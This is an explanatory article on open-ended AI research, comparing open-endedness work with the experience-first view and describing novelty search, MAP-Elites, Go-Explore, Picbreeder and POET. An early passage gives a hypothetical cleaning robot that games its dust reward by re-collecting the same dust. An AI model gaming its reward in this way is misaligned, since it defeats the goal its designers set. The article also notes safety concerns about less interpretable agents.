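# Open-ended AI and foundation models: can machines direct their own discovery?

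## Human data, experience and open-ended search

Open-endedness research in artificial intelligence aims to build systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed end goal. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), the idea developed among researchers working on evolutionary algorithms and artificial life (computer simulations of living populations), and reached reinforcement learning and robotics only later. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune pioneered it within AI, according to *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

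In the position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and six colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argued that any AI able to outdo people across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. They also argued that the way to build such an AI is to combine open-ended search with existing large models.

A year later, Silver and Sutton (2025) made what looks like a rival proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predicted that the strongest agents will learn mainly from data they generate by acting, and that this data will eventually dwarf human-made data. David Silver played a central part in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped found reinforcement learning. Their essay and the position paper are the two reference texts for the dispute,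 and both assume that readers know terms from earlier work.

### Agents, rewards and exploration

An agent is anything that acts and observes the results, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. Its environment is the world, real or simulated, in which it acts. For the vacuum cleaner, this is the flat it moves through. Its policy is the rule that turns what its sensors report into its next move. A crude policy would be to turn left whenever something blocks the way. The reward is a number that measures how well things went, such as one point for each gram of dust collected. The designer picks the reward, which is harder than it looks. A robot that earns points for dust collected, and not for a clean floor, could earn more by emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the same dust again.

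Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know. Suppose the robot has found some dust in the kitchen every day. It can return there, which is exploitation, or try the space under the bed, which may hold nothing or a year's worth of dust. Looking under the bed takes time today, and any benefit comes later, from better-informed trips.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent improves its policy through trial and error to collect more reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, likens it to operant conditioning in psychology, where actions that lead to rewards become more likely and agents learn not to repeat the rest. In most such systems the policy is a neural network, and learning changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Silver and Sutton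 use a wider definition that also includes agents that adapt to feedback within the text they are currently working on, without changing their weights.

The method works best in games. In self-play, a Go program plays against itself or earlier versions of itself and is rewarded for winning. It doesn't need to be given game records, and because its opponent improves whenever it does, the games stay hard enough for it to learn from. The program therefore keeps generating useful data as it improves, and both camps want to reproduce this property in other domains.

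### Learning from what people have written

In pretraining, by contrast, a language model receives the start of a sentence from a book or a web page, such as "Water boils at a hundred", and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the word that the human author wrote more probable. Repeated over a large part of the internet, this teaches the model a great deal about grammar, facts and ways of reasoning. Pretraining has no environment in the sense above, because the page stays the same whatever the model predicts. The training therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the model had done something different.

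A foundation model is a large model that is trained on a vast body of human-made data and can be used for many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. One such model can write a poem, work through a physics exercise and summarise a contract, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go.

Developers rarely stop at pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model given the right incentives worked out problem-solving strategies without being taught the steps. Some systems therefore already learn from both human data and trial and error. Silver and Sutton's phrase "era of human data" refers to which source supplies most of what a model learns and which one limits how much it can learn.

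### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm improves designs by copying them with small random changes and discarding the worse copies. Suppose an engineer wants a two-legged robot to walk. She begins with a population of two hundred controllers, each a list of random numbers that set how the legs swing. A fitness function scores each controller by how many metres the robot covers before it falls over. Selection keeps the best twenty, and mutation makes ten copies of each with slight random changes. She tests the new two hundred the same way. Most changes make a controller worse, but a few help, and after many rounds the descendants of those improved controllers fill the population.

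The method can work from how far the robot got, without any information about which step caused the fall. But it takes an enormous number of trials, most of them useless, and the waste becomes severe when the method is used to evolve computer programs, since a random change to a program usually breaks it.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a language model, because it is trained on so many texts and programs, can make meaningful changes to a text or program and help judge which variants deserve another round. It can therefore take over both mutation and selection. The fitness function, which expresses the engineer's goal as a number, is a separate matter. Much of the open-endedness tradition began with doubts about whether a fixed goal of this kind is a good guide to anything difficult.

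### What "open-ended" means

*Causality in the human niche* distinguishes open-ended systems, which leave room for true novelty and surprise, from closed ones, which can still be arbitrarily complex. A jigsaw puzzle with ten thousand pieces is complex but closed, because all its pieces are in the box from the start.

Biological evolution is the standard example of an open-ended process. Species adapt to their surroundings while other species adapt to them, and NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* explains that this can generate extraordinary complexity over vast stretches of time. Faster foxes favour the survival of faster rabbits, which in turn favour faster foxes. The process has no final goal. Technology develops in a similar way. Craftsmen ground lenses for spectacles, and other people put two lenses in a tube to make telescopes and microscopes. These opened up astronomy and the study of microbes,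 which had not concerned the spectacle makers. Science adds a deliberate step, since scientists who cannot measure something build a new instrument, form a hypothesis and test it, and the answer tends to raise new questions.

Recursive, a company founded to build open-ended AI, says on its homepage that open-ended processes led "from the first replicating molecule to the moon" and have no ceiling. The first claim is a fair summary of the record, but the second is a conjecture, because people have observed any process for only a finite time.

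An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Hughes and colleagues define this formally in terms of how well the observer can predict what comes next. A machine that prints random digits is not open-ended, because although its output keeps changing, reading earlier pages doesn't help an observer predict later ones.

Learning environments can be exhausted, as human data can. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that fixed environments and limited training data both keep a model's learning experiences static, which constrains what it can become. Even an agent that learns only from its own actions will stop learning once it masters its environment, if that environment is one small simulated maze.

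### Two answers to one shortage

Both reference texts start from the worry that AI built on human text will run short of things to learn. Part of the worry is about supply. Hughes and colleagues, citing a 2022 projection, expect that high-quality text and images for training may soon run out, and Silver and Sutton write that the best sources are already used up or soon will be. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was talking of "peak data" in 2024. The other part is about content, since no amount of existing text can contain a theorem that nobody has proved or a drug that nobody has made.

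The argument about content is stronger than the one about supply because it would hold even if text were unlimited. But it does not rule out that a model trained on text could combine its training material into something new, and opponents focus on this gap. On supply, Silver and Sutton write that progress from imitating human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" but give no figure or reference. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, disagree with the general diagnosis and believe that language models can still go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

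If we accept this diagnosis, there are two proposed remedies. Hughes and colleagues would keep the foundation model and build a process around it that proposes new things, tests them and builds on the results, much as science does. The model's knowledge of what people care about would guide the search away from endless trivia. Silver and Sutton would rely more on agents that act over long periods and learn from the measured consequences, because they think human judgement limits what an agent can find.

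The two approaches overlap. Both camps want data that the system makes for itself, and Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness "fundamentally an *experiential* process", a phrase that would fit in Silver and Sutton's later essay. Tom Schaul, who co-wrote the position paper, is also among the four colleagues whom Silver and Sutton thank for comments. However, the essay's forty-five references include neither the position paper nor anything by Stanley, Lehman or Clune.

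Both texts also cite AlphaGo. Hughes and colleagues treat it as their leading example of an open-ended system. Its training produced a series of policies whose moves surprised expert players. The players studied these moves and improved, but still lost to the next version. Silver and Sutton list the AlphaGo paper among the successes of self-play but focus on a successor, AlphaZero, whose new strategies changed how people play chess and Go.

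The original AlphaGo began by imitating records of human games. AlphaGo Zero began from "completely random behavior" and ended up much stronger, as a member of the team recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*. Human data therefore turned out to be dispensable in Go. But Go is close to the easiest case for learning without it, because the rules are fixed, the games are quick to simulate and nobody disputes who won. Hughes and colleagues say that self-play of this kind cannot by itself discover new science, and Silver and Sutton concede that such agents never made the leap from closed problems to open ones with many ill-defined rewards. AlphaGo's results therefore don't settle which camp is right about other domains.

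Investors have backed the two ideas separately. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn reports. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by one of the investors, describes the plan as "no pre-training, no human data". Sutton has co-founded a company called Oak Lab, and he and his partner Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton expects the world to look back on language models as a "momentary fixation", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

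Recursive, a company in the open-endedness camp, counts Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, an author of the position paper, among its co-founders, according to *Recursive Superintelligence* by its investor GV. It raised $650 million on the thesis that "open-ended algorithms" are the fastest path to superintelligence, but had published no concrete technical results at the time, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Sums like these are evidence of how strongly people believe in a route, but not of whether it works.

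### Where the two camps part

Whether the camps are allies or rivals depends on five things: the starting point, who or what decides what is worth pursuing, what produces the gains, where the gains are stored, and safety.

A system can start with most of what people have written or with nothing. Proponents of learning from experience have taken different positions on this. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, which trained first on around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Ineffable's clean-slate approach is much stricter about human data.

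A system that makes endless new things needs some way to judge which of them deserve more effort. Hughes and colleagues would leave much of this judgment to foundation models, which have absorbed human notions of what is interesting. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards based on the measured effects of an action in the world. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions that changing the source of the reward does not necessarily change the source of the experience. For example, a program can grade exercises that people wrote, and the reverse is also possible.

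When a language model proposes programs, a search keeps the best ones and a person has written the scoring rule, any of the three may deserve most of the credit for a discovery. The discovery alone doesn't show which one does. To find out, researchers have to remove one component, or replace it with a weaker one, and run the system again.

Systems that improve through their own experience differ in where they store their gains. Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, saves each skill it has verified to a library and reuses it later. It gets better at Minecraft, but the language model's weights do not change. AlphaGo's training, by contrast, improved the network itself. If self-generated data is supposed to replace human data in making models stronger, a growing library may not be enough.

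The camps differ less on safety, since each acknowledges risks in its own approach. Clune, who has spent much of his career on open-ended algorithms, writes that such algorithms carry unique dangers because they are creative and can surprise their makers (Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*). Silver and Sutton grant that agents pursuing long-term goals in the world give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

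## The case for search without a fixed goal

Stanley, Lehman and Clune argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful it becomes as a guide. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it, so a search that keeps only what looks closest to the goal discards them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* cites the history of evolution, technology, mathematics and art, which all advanced without a single fixed goal. This is weak evidence on its own, because individual inventors often did have goals and nobody can rerun history with different ones. Experiments can provide stronger evidence, because researchers can run the same algorithm with and without the goal as its guide.

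### Deception and stepping stones

Suppose a robot has to drive through a maze within a time limit, and the designer scores each controller by the robot's straight-line distance from the exit when time runs out. A corridor straight ahead of the start ends at a wall ten centimetres short of the exit. The only route to the exit turns away from it at first and goes round the outside. A controller that drives up the corridor finishes ten centimetres from the exit and scores very well, while one that manages only the first bend of the outside route finishes two metres away and scores very badly. Selection copies the first controller and discards the second. After some rounds, nearly every robot in the population ends up at the wall, and almost any small change to its controller makes the score worse.

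Researchers call such a problem deceptive. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the word for any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They blame the objective, not the algorithm. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. The push is a stepping stone, a discovery that a later one depends on even though it doesn't look like progress at the time.

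Engineers had remedies for dead ends long before 2011. They could keep the population varied by making similar designs compete mainly with each other, or they could break a hard task into steps of increasing difficulty. Lehman and Stanley reply that a varied population still ultimately follows the objective, and that graded steps work only if the designer already knows the stepping stones. Designers usually don't know them when the goal is ambitious. Much of the position depends on this point, which is more convincing for inventing a new kind of machine than for solving a maze that anyone can see from above.

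Researchers in artificial life had already tried doing without a goal. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for the resources of a virtual computer. Parasites appeared, and then programs immune to them. But it was hard to keep Tierra and similar worlds producing new things, and researchers commonly concluded that the worlds needed to be more detailed and lifelike. Lehman and Stanley suggested a shortcut, which was to measure newness and select for it directly.

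### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that replaces the fitness score with a novelty score. The designer first picks a behaviour descriptor, the few measured features used to judge whether two solutions behave differently. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, so two robots stuck in the same corner count as the same even if they took different routes there.

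The algorithm then runs every controller in the population, records its descriptor and compares it with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score ρ of a behaviour x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

High-scoring controllers reproduce with random changes, and any behaviour whose score passes a threshold enters the archive. The program checks whether a controller has reached the exit only so that it can stop the search.

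Suppose behaviours are points on a line, with k = 2 and past behaviours at 0, 1, 2 and 9. A candidate at 3 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1, at distances of 1 and 2, so it scores their average, 1.5. A candidate at 6 has its nearest neighbours at 9 and 2, at distances of 3 and 4, and scores 3.5, so novelty search favours it. A candidate at 7 would also have scored 3.5, but once the behaviour at 6 is in the archive, 7 has neighbours at distances of 1 and 2 and scores only 1.5. The reward for reaching an area falls once the search has been there, which pushes the population onward. Without an archive, the population could drift to a new area and then back to an old one, because there would be no record of the earlier visit.

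Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search isn't just a slow way of trying everything. First, a vast number of different controllers produce the same behaviour, and walls and physics limit how many behaviours are possible. Second, their algorithm starts with very simple neural networks and adds parts over time, so simple behaviours tend to come first. For example, a two-legged robot learning to walk starts by falling over. Novelty search rewards it for falling in new ways, and once it has fallen in most of the ways available, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for a while.

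### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had six sensors measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle and four indicating the rough direction of the exit. A small neural network turned the readings into movements. They used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, with the same settings, and changed only the score. In one version the score was closeness to the exit, in another it was novelty, and in a third it was random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trial drives per run.

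Novelty search and goal-driven search, which selected for closeness to the exit, both solved a moderately deceptive maze in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 drives on average and goal-driven search about 56,000. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In a harder maze, where the robot first had to go a long way in the wrong direction, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-driven search succeeded in three and random selection in four, so selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting at random.

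The result is striking, but the mazes were designed to be deceptive. A score that measured the remaining distance along the corridors would probably have led the robot out, though to write such a score you have to solve the maze yourself. The walking robot is a fairer test because the task was not designed to be deceptive. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point and could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. The descriptor was the position of its centre of mass, sampled once a second. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those from the goal-driven search walked 2.88 metres. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the goal-driven search covered 6.8 metres. More than 40 percent of the goal-driven runs got stuck on gaits of fewer than four steps,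 much as the maze robot got stuck in dead-end corridors.

So the advantage carries over to a problem with natural difficulties, although it is much smaller there than in the hard maze. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than goal-driven search. They also point out that it does not reward refining what it finds. If a robot reaches the exit clumsily, a smoother drive to the same spot earns nothing. They suggest refining its best finds with an ordinary optimiser, or rewarding novelty and performance together.

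### Keeping the best of every kind

A search that rewards both novelty and quality has to settle which solutions to compare with each other. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) retells Lehman and Stanley's argument that a single speed contest among butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers is a poor way to breed the fastest butterfly, and that each creature should compete only with others like it. Quality-diversity algorithms apply this idea to search for a large set of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* describes individuals as competing within a niche, while species in different niches don't compete directly.

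Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites is the simplest of these algorithms. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into steps to form a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features. The program starts by placing some random solutions in the grid. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, makes a changed copy, and measures the copy's features and performance. If the cell matching those features is empty or holds a worse-performing solution, the program stores the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

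Suppose an engineer wants fast robots and sorts them by height and weight, with two levels for each. The table shows the speeds on her grid after each event in a short made-up run.

| Event | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random robots start the grid | 3 | empty | empty | 5 |
| The short light robot yields a tall light copy with speed 1 | 3 | empty | 1 | 5 |
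| The short light robot yields a short light copy with speed 2 | 3 | empty | 1 | 5 |
| The tall light robot yields a tall heavy copy with speed 7 | 3 | empty | 1 | 7 |

The tall light robot is the slowest on the grid, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would soon have dropped it. This search keeps it because its cell was empty, and a changed copy of it becomes the fastest robot. The search discards the copy with speed 2, even though it is faster than the tall light robot, because its cell already holds a robot with speed 3. The short heavy cell stays empty, either because the search has not yet found such a robot or because one is physically impossible.

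The run in the table includes a lucky stepping stone by design, so it doesn't show whether they occur in real searches. Mouret and Clune studied small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern was present on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. Their grid sorted the networks by how much wiring they used and how far they split into separate modules. They traced the ancestry of four elites picked at random and found that the lines of descent often passed through many distant regions of the grid. Over 20 runs of each, MAP-Elites also found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best network. They think this is because the retina problem is deceptive. They released the paper as a preliminary draft and said they would redo all its experiments, so the margins are less certain than the design of the algorithm, which became a standard tool.

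### A damaged robot and two Atari games

Cully, Clune and colleagues applied such a grid to a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015). The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers set its gait. The behaviour descriptor was the share of time each leg spends on the ground, divided into five levels per leg, which gives a grid of 15,625 cells. Before the robot walked, they simulated millions of gaits and kept the fastest one found for each pattern of leg use, which produced a map of about 13,000 gaits.

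They then tested the robot with four kinds of damage: one leg shortened by half, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, and two legs missing. Without diagnosing the damage, the robot tried the most promising gait from the map, measured its speed with an onboard camera, and updated the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a gait it had tried exceeded 90 percent of the best speed it still predicted for any other. Across the four kinds of damage, the median time was about a minute and the median number of trials was eight. The gaits it settled on reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached 0.03 to 0.05 on the damaged robot. Without the map, the same kind of trial-and-error search over the 36 numbers found no working gait.

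The experiment shows that a varied collection is worth having when nobody knows in advance which item will be needed. A search for the single fastest gait would have left the robot with one way of walking, which might have relied on the missing leg. The experiment doesn't show that goals are harmful, because the robot still has the goal of walking fast.

Go-Explore, which Lehman, Stanley and Clune all worked on, applies the idea of an archive to reinforcement learning. Its test cases were old Atari games in which points come rarely. Many algorithms for such games give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues thought that two faults held these algorithms back, which they called detachment and derailment, in *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021). In detachment, an agent might explore part of a left corridor, wander into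 the right one, and have no bonus left to lead it back to where it stopped on the left. In derailment, the agent makes random moves on its way back to a promising place and, for example, falls off a ledge before it arrives.

Go-Explore stores promising situations in an archive, returns to one of them without exploring on the way, and then explores from there, adding new situations to the archive. Returning is easy in a game simulator because the program can reload a saved position. If the real game includes chance events, a further stage trains a policy on the best recorded routes until it can handle those events.

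According to *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier account of the method, agents without an exploration bonus had scored at most 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, even after up to 22 billion frames of play. The best agents with a bonus averaged around 11,500. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 without knowledge of the game and 666,474 with some simple knowledge of it, and one run with that knowledge passed 18 million. On Pitfall, where agents without a bonus had never scored above zero, Go-Explore averaged 59,494 with such knowledge. The later paper reports results above human level on every Atari game where earlier algorithms had fallen short of it.

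These results strongly support one part of the position, that a search does better if it keeps many starting points, including ones that don't look promising. They are weaker evidence for giving up goals, since Go-Explore still uses the game's score to choose which routes to learn from. The jump in score from 43,763 to 666,474 shows how much the method gains when people specify which features of the game matter.

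### Picbreeder

The most quoted evidence for searching without a goal comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 to about 2016. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that calculated the brightness of a point from its position. A visitor saw 15 pictures, clicked on the ones she liked, and received 15 new ones made by randomly changing the networks behind her choices. When she was satisfied, she could publish the result, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. Visitors had different tastes, and the site as a whole had no particular goal. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the visitors with AI models, uses a record of 9,758 published pictures. Among them are a butterfly, a dolphin, an apple and a car whose published ancestors include a face, an eye and a frog.

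Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an algorithm could find such pictures when given them as goals. They set six pictures that people had already bred on the site as separate targets for the same algorithm, with the same kind of network. They scored each candidate by how closely it matched the target, point by point. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each.

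The search reproduced the simplest target, a pattern from the first generation, in 14 of 20 runs, and a crescent in 11. It reproduced a picture of an eye only once, after 4,840 generations, though a person had bred that picture in 12. It never reproduced the other three targets, including the site's well-known skull. Visitors had bred the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, a little over 1,100 in total, whereas a failed run went through 4.5 million. Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks, with those that drew the crescent averaging about 20 parts, compared with seven in the original.

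Woolley and Stanley tested whether the score was a poor measure of likeness by giving the algorithm the right network structure for the simplest target and letting it adjust only the connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, which suggests that the score was not the problem. They also argue that a better measure of likeness would make matters worse. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a score that measured resemblance to a skull more accurately would rate those images lower.

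A second objection is harder to answer. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after people had found them, and a process with many possible outcomes is unlikely to repeat any particular one. A shuffled pack of cards will almost certainly never come up in the same order again, but this doesn't prove that shuffling without a goal is a good way to arrange cards. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge the problem and answer that the result to explain is the whole collection. The site kept producing recognisable pictures, which counts in the algorithm's favour even if it never makes the same skull twice. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the comparison, because producing one chosen picture is much harder than producing any of the thousands that somebody would like.

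Later work also narrows Woolley and Stanley's failure to evolutionary search that follows a single score. Earle and colleagues report that adding quality-diversity to the search helps, and that gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks, reproduces the pictures well when the network's structure is set in advance. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each connection, so it gets far more information from the goal than a single score provides. But it needs the finished picture as a target, and in 2008 nobody had a picture of the skull.

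Picbreeder was less aimless than "search without a goal" suggests. Nobody was trying to produce a skull, but at every step a person looked at 15 pictures and used their own taste to choose which to keep.

### Where novelty search gets lost

Without a person in the loop, novelty search relies only on its descriptor to determine what matters, and it can wander. Lehman and Stanley found this when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, letting the robot drive off into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in five of 100 runs and goal-driven search in two of 100, a difference that could be chance. Outside the maze, a robot can always reach a new place by setting off at a slightly different angle, but this doesn't help it learn to navigate corridors.

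Other researchers report the same weakness. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites Cuccu and Gomez, among others, for the finding that novelty search can do badly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features irrelevant to the task. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that the method gets lost in unrestricted domains.

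This happens because the score rewards distance from past behaviours, so the search tends to spread out evenly. The end points of Lehman and Stanley's robots covered the mazes much more evenly under novelty search than under goal-driven search, and Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, interpret earlier experiments as showing that an archive makes coverage more uniform. Uniform coverage is fine in a small space, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature has ten steps, two features make 100 combinations and six make a million. If a search spreads evenly over a million combinations, nearly all its effort will go to ones that nobody wants.

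Lehman and Stanley also found a case where a much larger descriptor did little harm. They described each robot by 200 points along its route instead of only its final position, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to the search starting with simple networks, which can't yet produce the endless chaotic routes that such a descriptor would reward. Another reason may be that each point lies close to the one before it, so the 200 points are not independent. The number of features therefore matters less than how many different but useless behaviours the search can easily reach. There were few of these in the enclosed maze and a great many outside its walls.

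The usual reply is to bring back some kind of goal. One option is to reward performance alongside novelty, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* does. Quality-diversity is another, and Lehman and Stanley suggest a third, which rewards novelty only in solutions that meet a minimum standard, much as an animal can live in any way that lets it reproduce. All of these are less radical than the original idea, but the evidence supports well the weaker claim that, in deceptive problems, a search should not use a single measure of progress alone to decide what to keep.

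Limits on the space also have a drawback. The walls of a maze make novelty search efficient, but the search will eventually run out of interestingly different places to end up. One response is POET, a system that creates new environments alongside its agents.

### The descriptor and the person who writes it

Somebody still has to choose the descriptor. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the hand-designed behaviour space as central to novelty search, and explains that the designer needs prior knowledge of the system and the task to fit it to the problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that if a person writes the function that defines what counts as different, then the exploration, the diversity and even the final reward all depend on that person's beliefs. On this view, the designer's assumptions still direct the search, but through the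 descriptor instead of an explicit goal.

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments show that novelty search suffers when the descriptor groups stepping stones with dead ends, but much less when the descriptor is only imprecise. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs when they described each robot by its final position. It solved the maze in only 11 when they used just the robot's distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical. They also tried laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots in the same square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, novelty search still solved the maze, though it took about three times as many drives as usual.

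Cully and colleagues similarly found that their robot recovered about as well with six features drawn at random from a list of 63 as with the features they had chosen. So the designer doesn't need to know in advance which features to choose, although people had drawn up the list and everything on it described how a legged robot moves. Later methods such as AURORA and dimensionless MAP-Elites, both mentioned in *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), further reduce the dependence on hand-made features.

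Even a good descriptor measures only difference. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, point out that a search for novelty alone can count noise, such as television static, as discovery. Hughes and colleagues' requirement that new things be learnable rules this out. Momennejad and Raileanu also object that an archive lets a system replay a stored skill in a similar situation but doesn't teach it to take skills apart and recombine the pieces. This seems fair for Cully's robot, which picks a gait from a list. It is less fair to MAP-Elites in general, which can combine parts of two stored solutions into a new one, though without any information about what the parts do.

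Neither learnability nor recombination determines what is worth having. Lehman and Stanley noticed this in 2011. Their search could keep producing new maze robots forever, each ending a tiny distance from the last, and each would be a new behaviour that no human observer would care about. They had a formula for newness but none for interest, so they left the gap between the two to future research.

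Picbreeder's users had filled that gap without a formula, because they could see when a blob was starting to look like a face. But people get tired, which limited how long earlier picture-breeding programs could run, and they can't look at millions of candidates the way a network trained on human data can. An early step was the Innovation Engine, which, as Earle and colleagues describe it, guided novelty search using distances inside a network already trained to classify images, so people no longer had to write down what makes two pictures different. Language models extend this to anything that people can describe in words. In QD-Rec, for example, a language model compares each new proposal with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is novel. For researchers who had spent years writing descriptors by hand, this was a strong reason to use foundation models in their searches,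 even though the models had learned from the human data that the searches were meant to go beyond.

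## The case for endlessly generated environments

Novelty search stops finding anything new once it has reached every place in a maze, and an agent that learns from reward stops improving once it has mastered its environment. Someone then has to supply a harder problem. For decades, researchers have set one challenge after another, from labelling photographs to Atari games to Go. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) asked whether an algorithm could invent the problems itself while learning to solve them.

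In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, but the game stays the same. Wang and colleagues write that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce a machine that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment also has to change, and eventually the reward does too.

### Clune's three pillars

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) turned this idea into a research programme for general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as people. He contrasts two routes. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and someone eventually combines dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. Clune thinks few people have faced up to how hard combining them would be. On the other route, researchers write an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns as much of the design as it can.

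Such an algorithm needs what Clune calls three pillars. It has to find good structures for neural networks, find good learning rules, and generate the environments in which the resulting agents learn. He considered the third the hardest and least studied, and POET his group's first step toward it.

One of Clune's two main reasons for preferring this route is the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions keep replacing hand-made ones. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand, then wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let the algorithm learn everything. Clune's paper, a founding text of the open-endedness camp, also relies on an argument by Sutton, one of the main thinkers of the experience-first camp, that simple methods able to use ever more computing power win in the long run.

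The approach has also worked once already, since Darwinian evolution began with simple replicators and produced the human mind. This shows that such a process can produce intelligence, but it is little evidence of how much computation the process needs. Clune granted that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and left open whether an algorithm could do the same with far less. He thought it more likely than not that his route would get there first, but he stressed how uncertain he was and wanted researchers to pursue both routes.

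Clune also distinguishes two ways of generating environments. A target-task generator makes exercises that prepare the learner for a known test, which he expects to work when the learner is already close to passing it. An open-ended generator has no target test and keeps producing new environments along with agents that can handle them, much as gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microbes inside them. Clune expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one of these environments, and says that we would know it when we saw it. This means he doesn't have to define general intelligence, but also that nobody could tell partway through whether the process was getting closer to it.

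### How POET works

In POET's test world, which is seen from the side, a two-legged robot has to cross an obstacle course. Ten range sensors scan the ground, and a small neural network turns their readings and the state of the robot's body into movements of its hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward, but it loses 100 points if it falls, and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved if the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points. A few numbers describe each course, such as the height of the tree stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground.

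The program begins with flat ground and an untrained robot, and then repeats four steps:

1. It copies courses on which the paired robot already scores at least 200, and changes some of their numbers slightly, for example by making the stumps a little taller.
2. It tests the new courses with robots it already has. It discards a course if the score is below 50, because the course is too hard to learn from, or above 300, because it is too easy. Among the rest it favours courses that differ from earlier ones.
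3. It trains each robot on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly different versions of the robot's network and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored best.
4. From time to time it tries the other robots on each course. If a visitor does better than the resident, either at once or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

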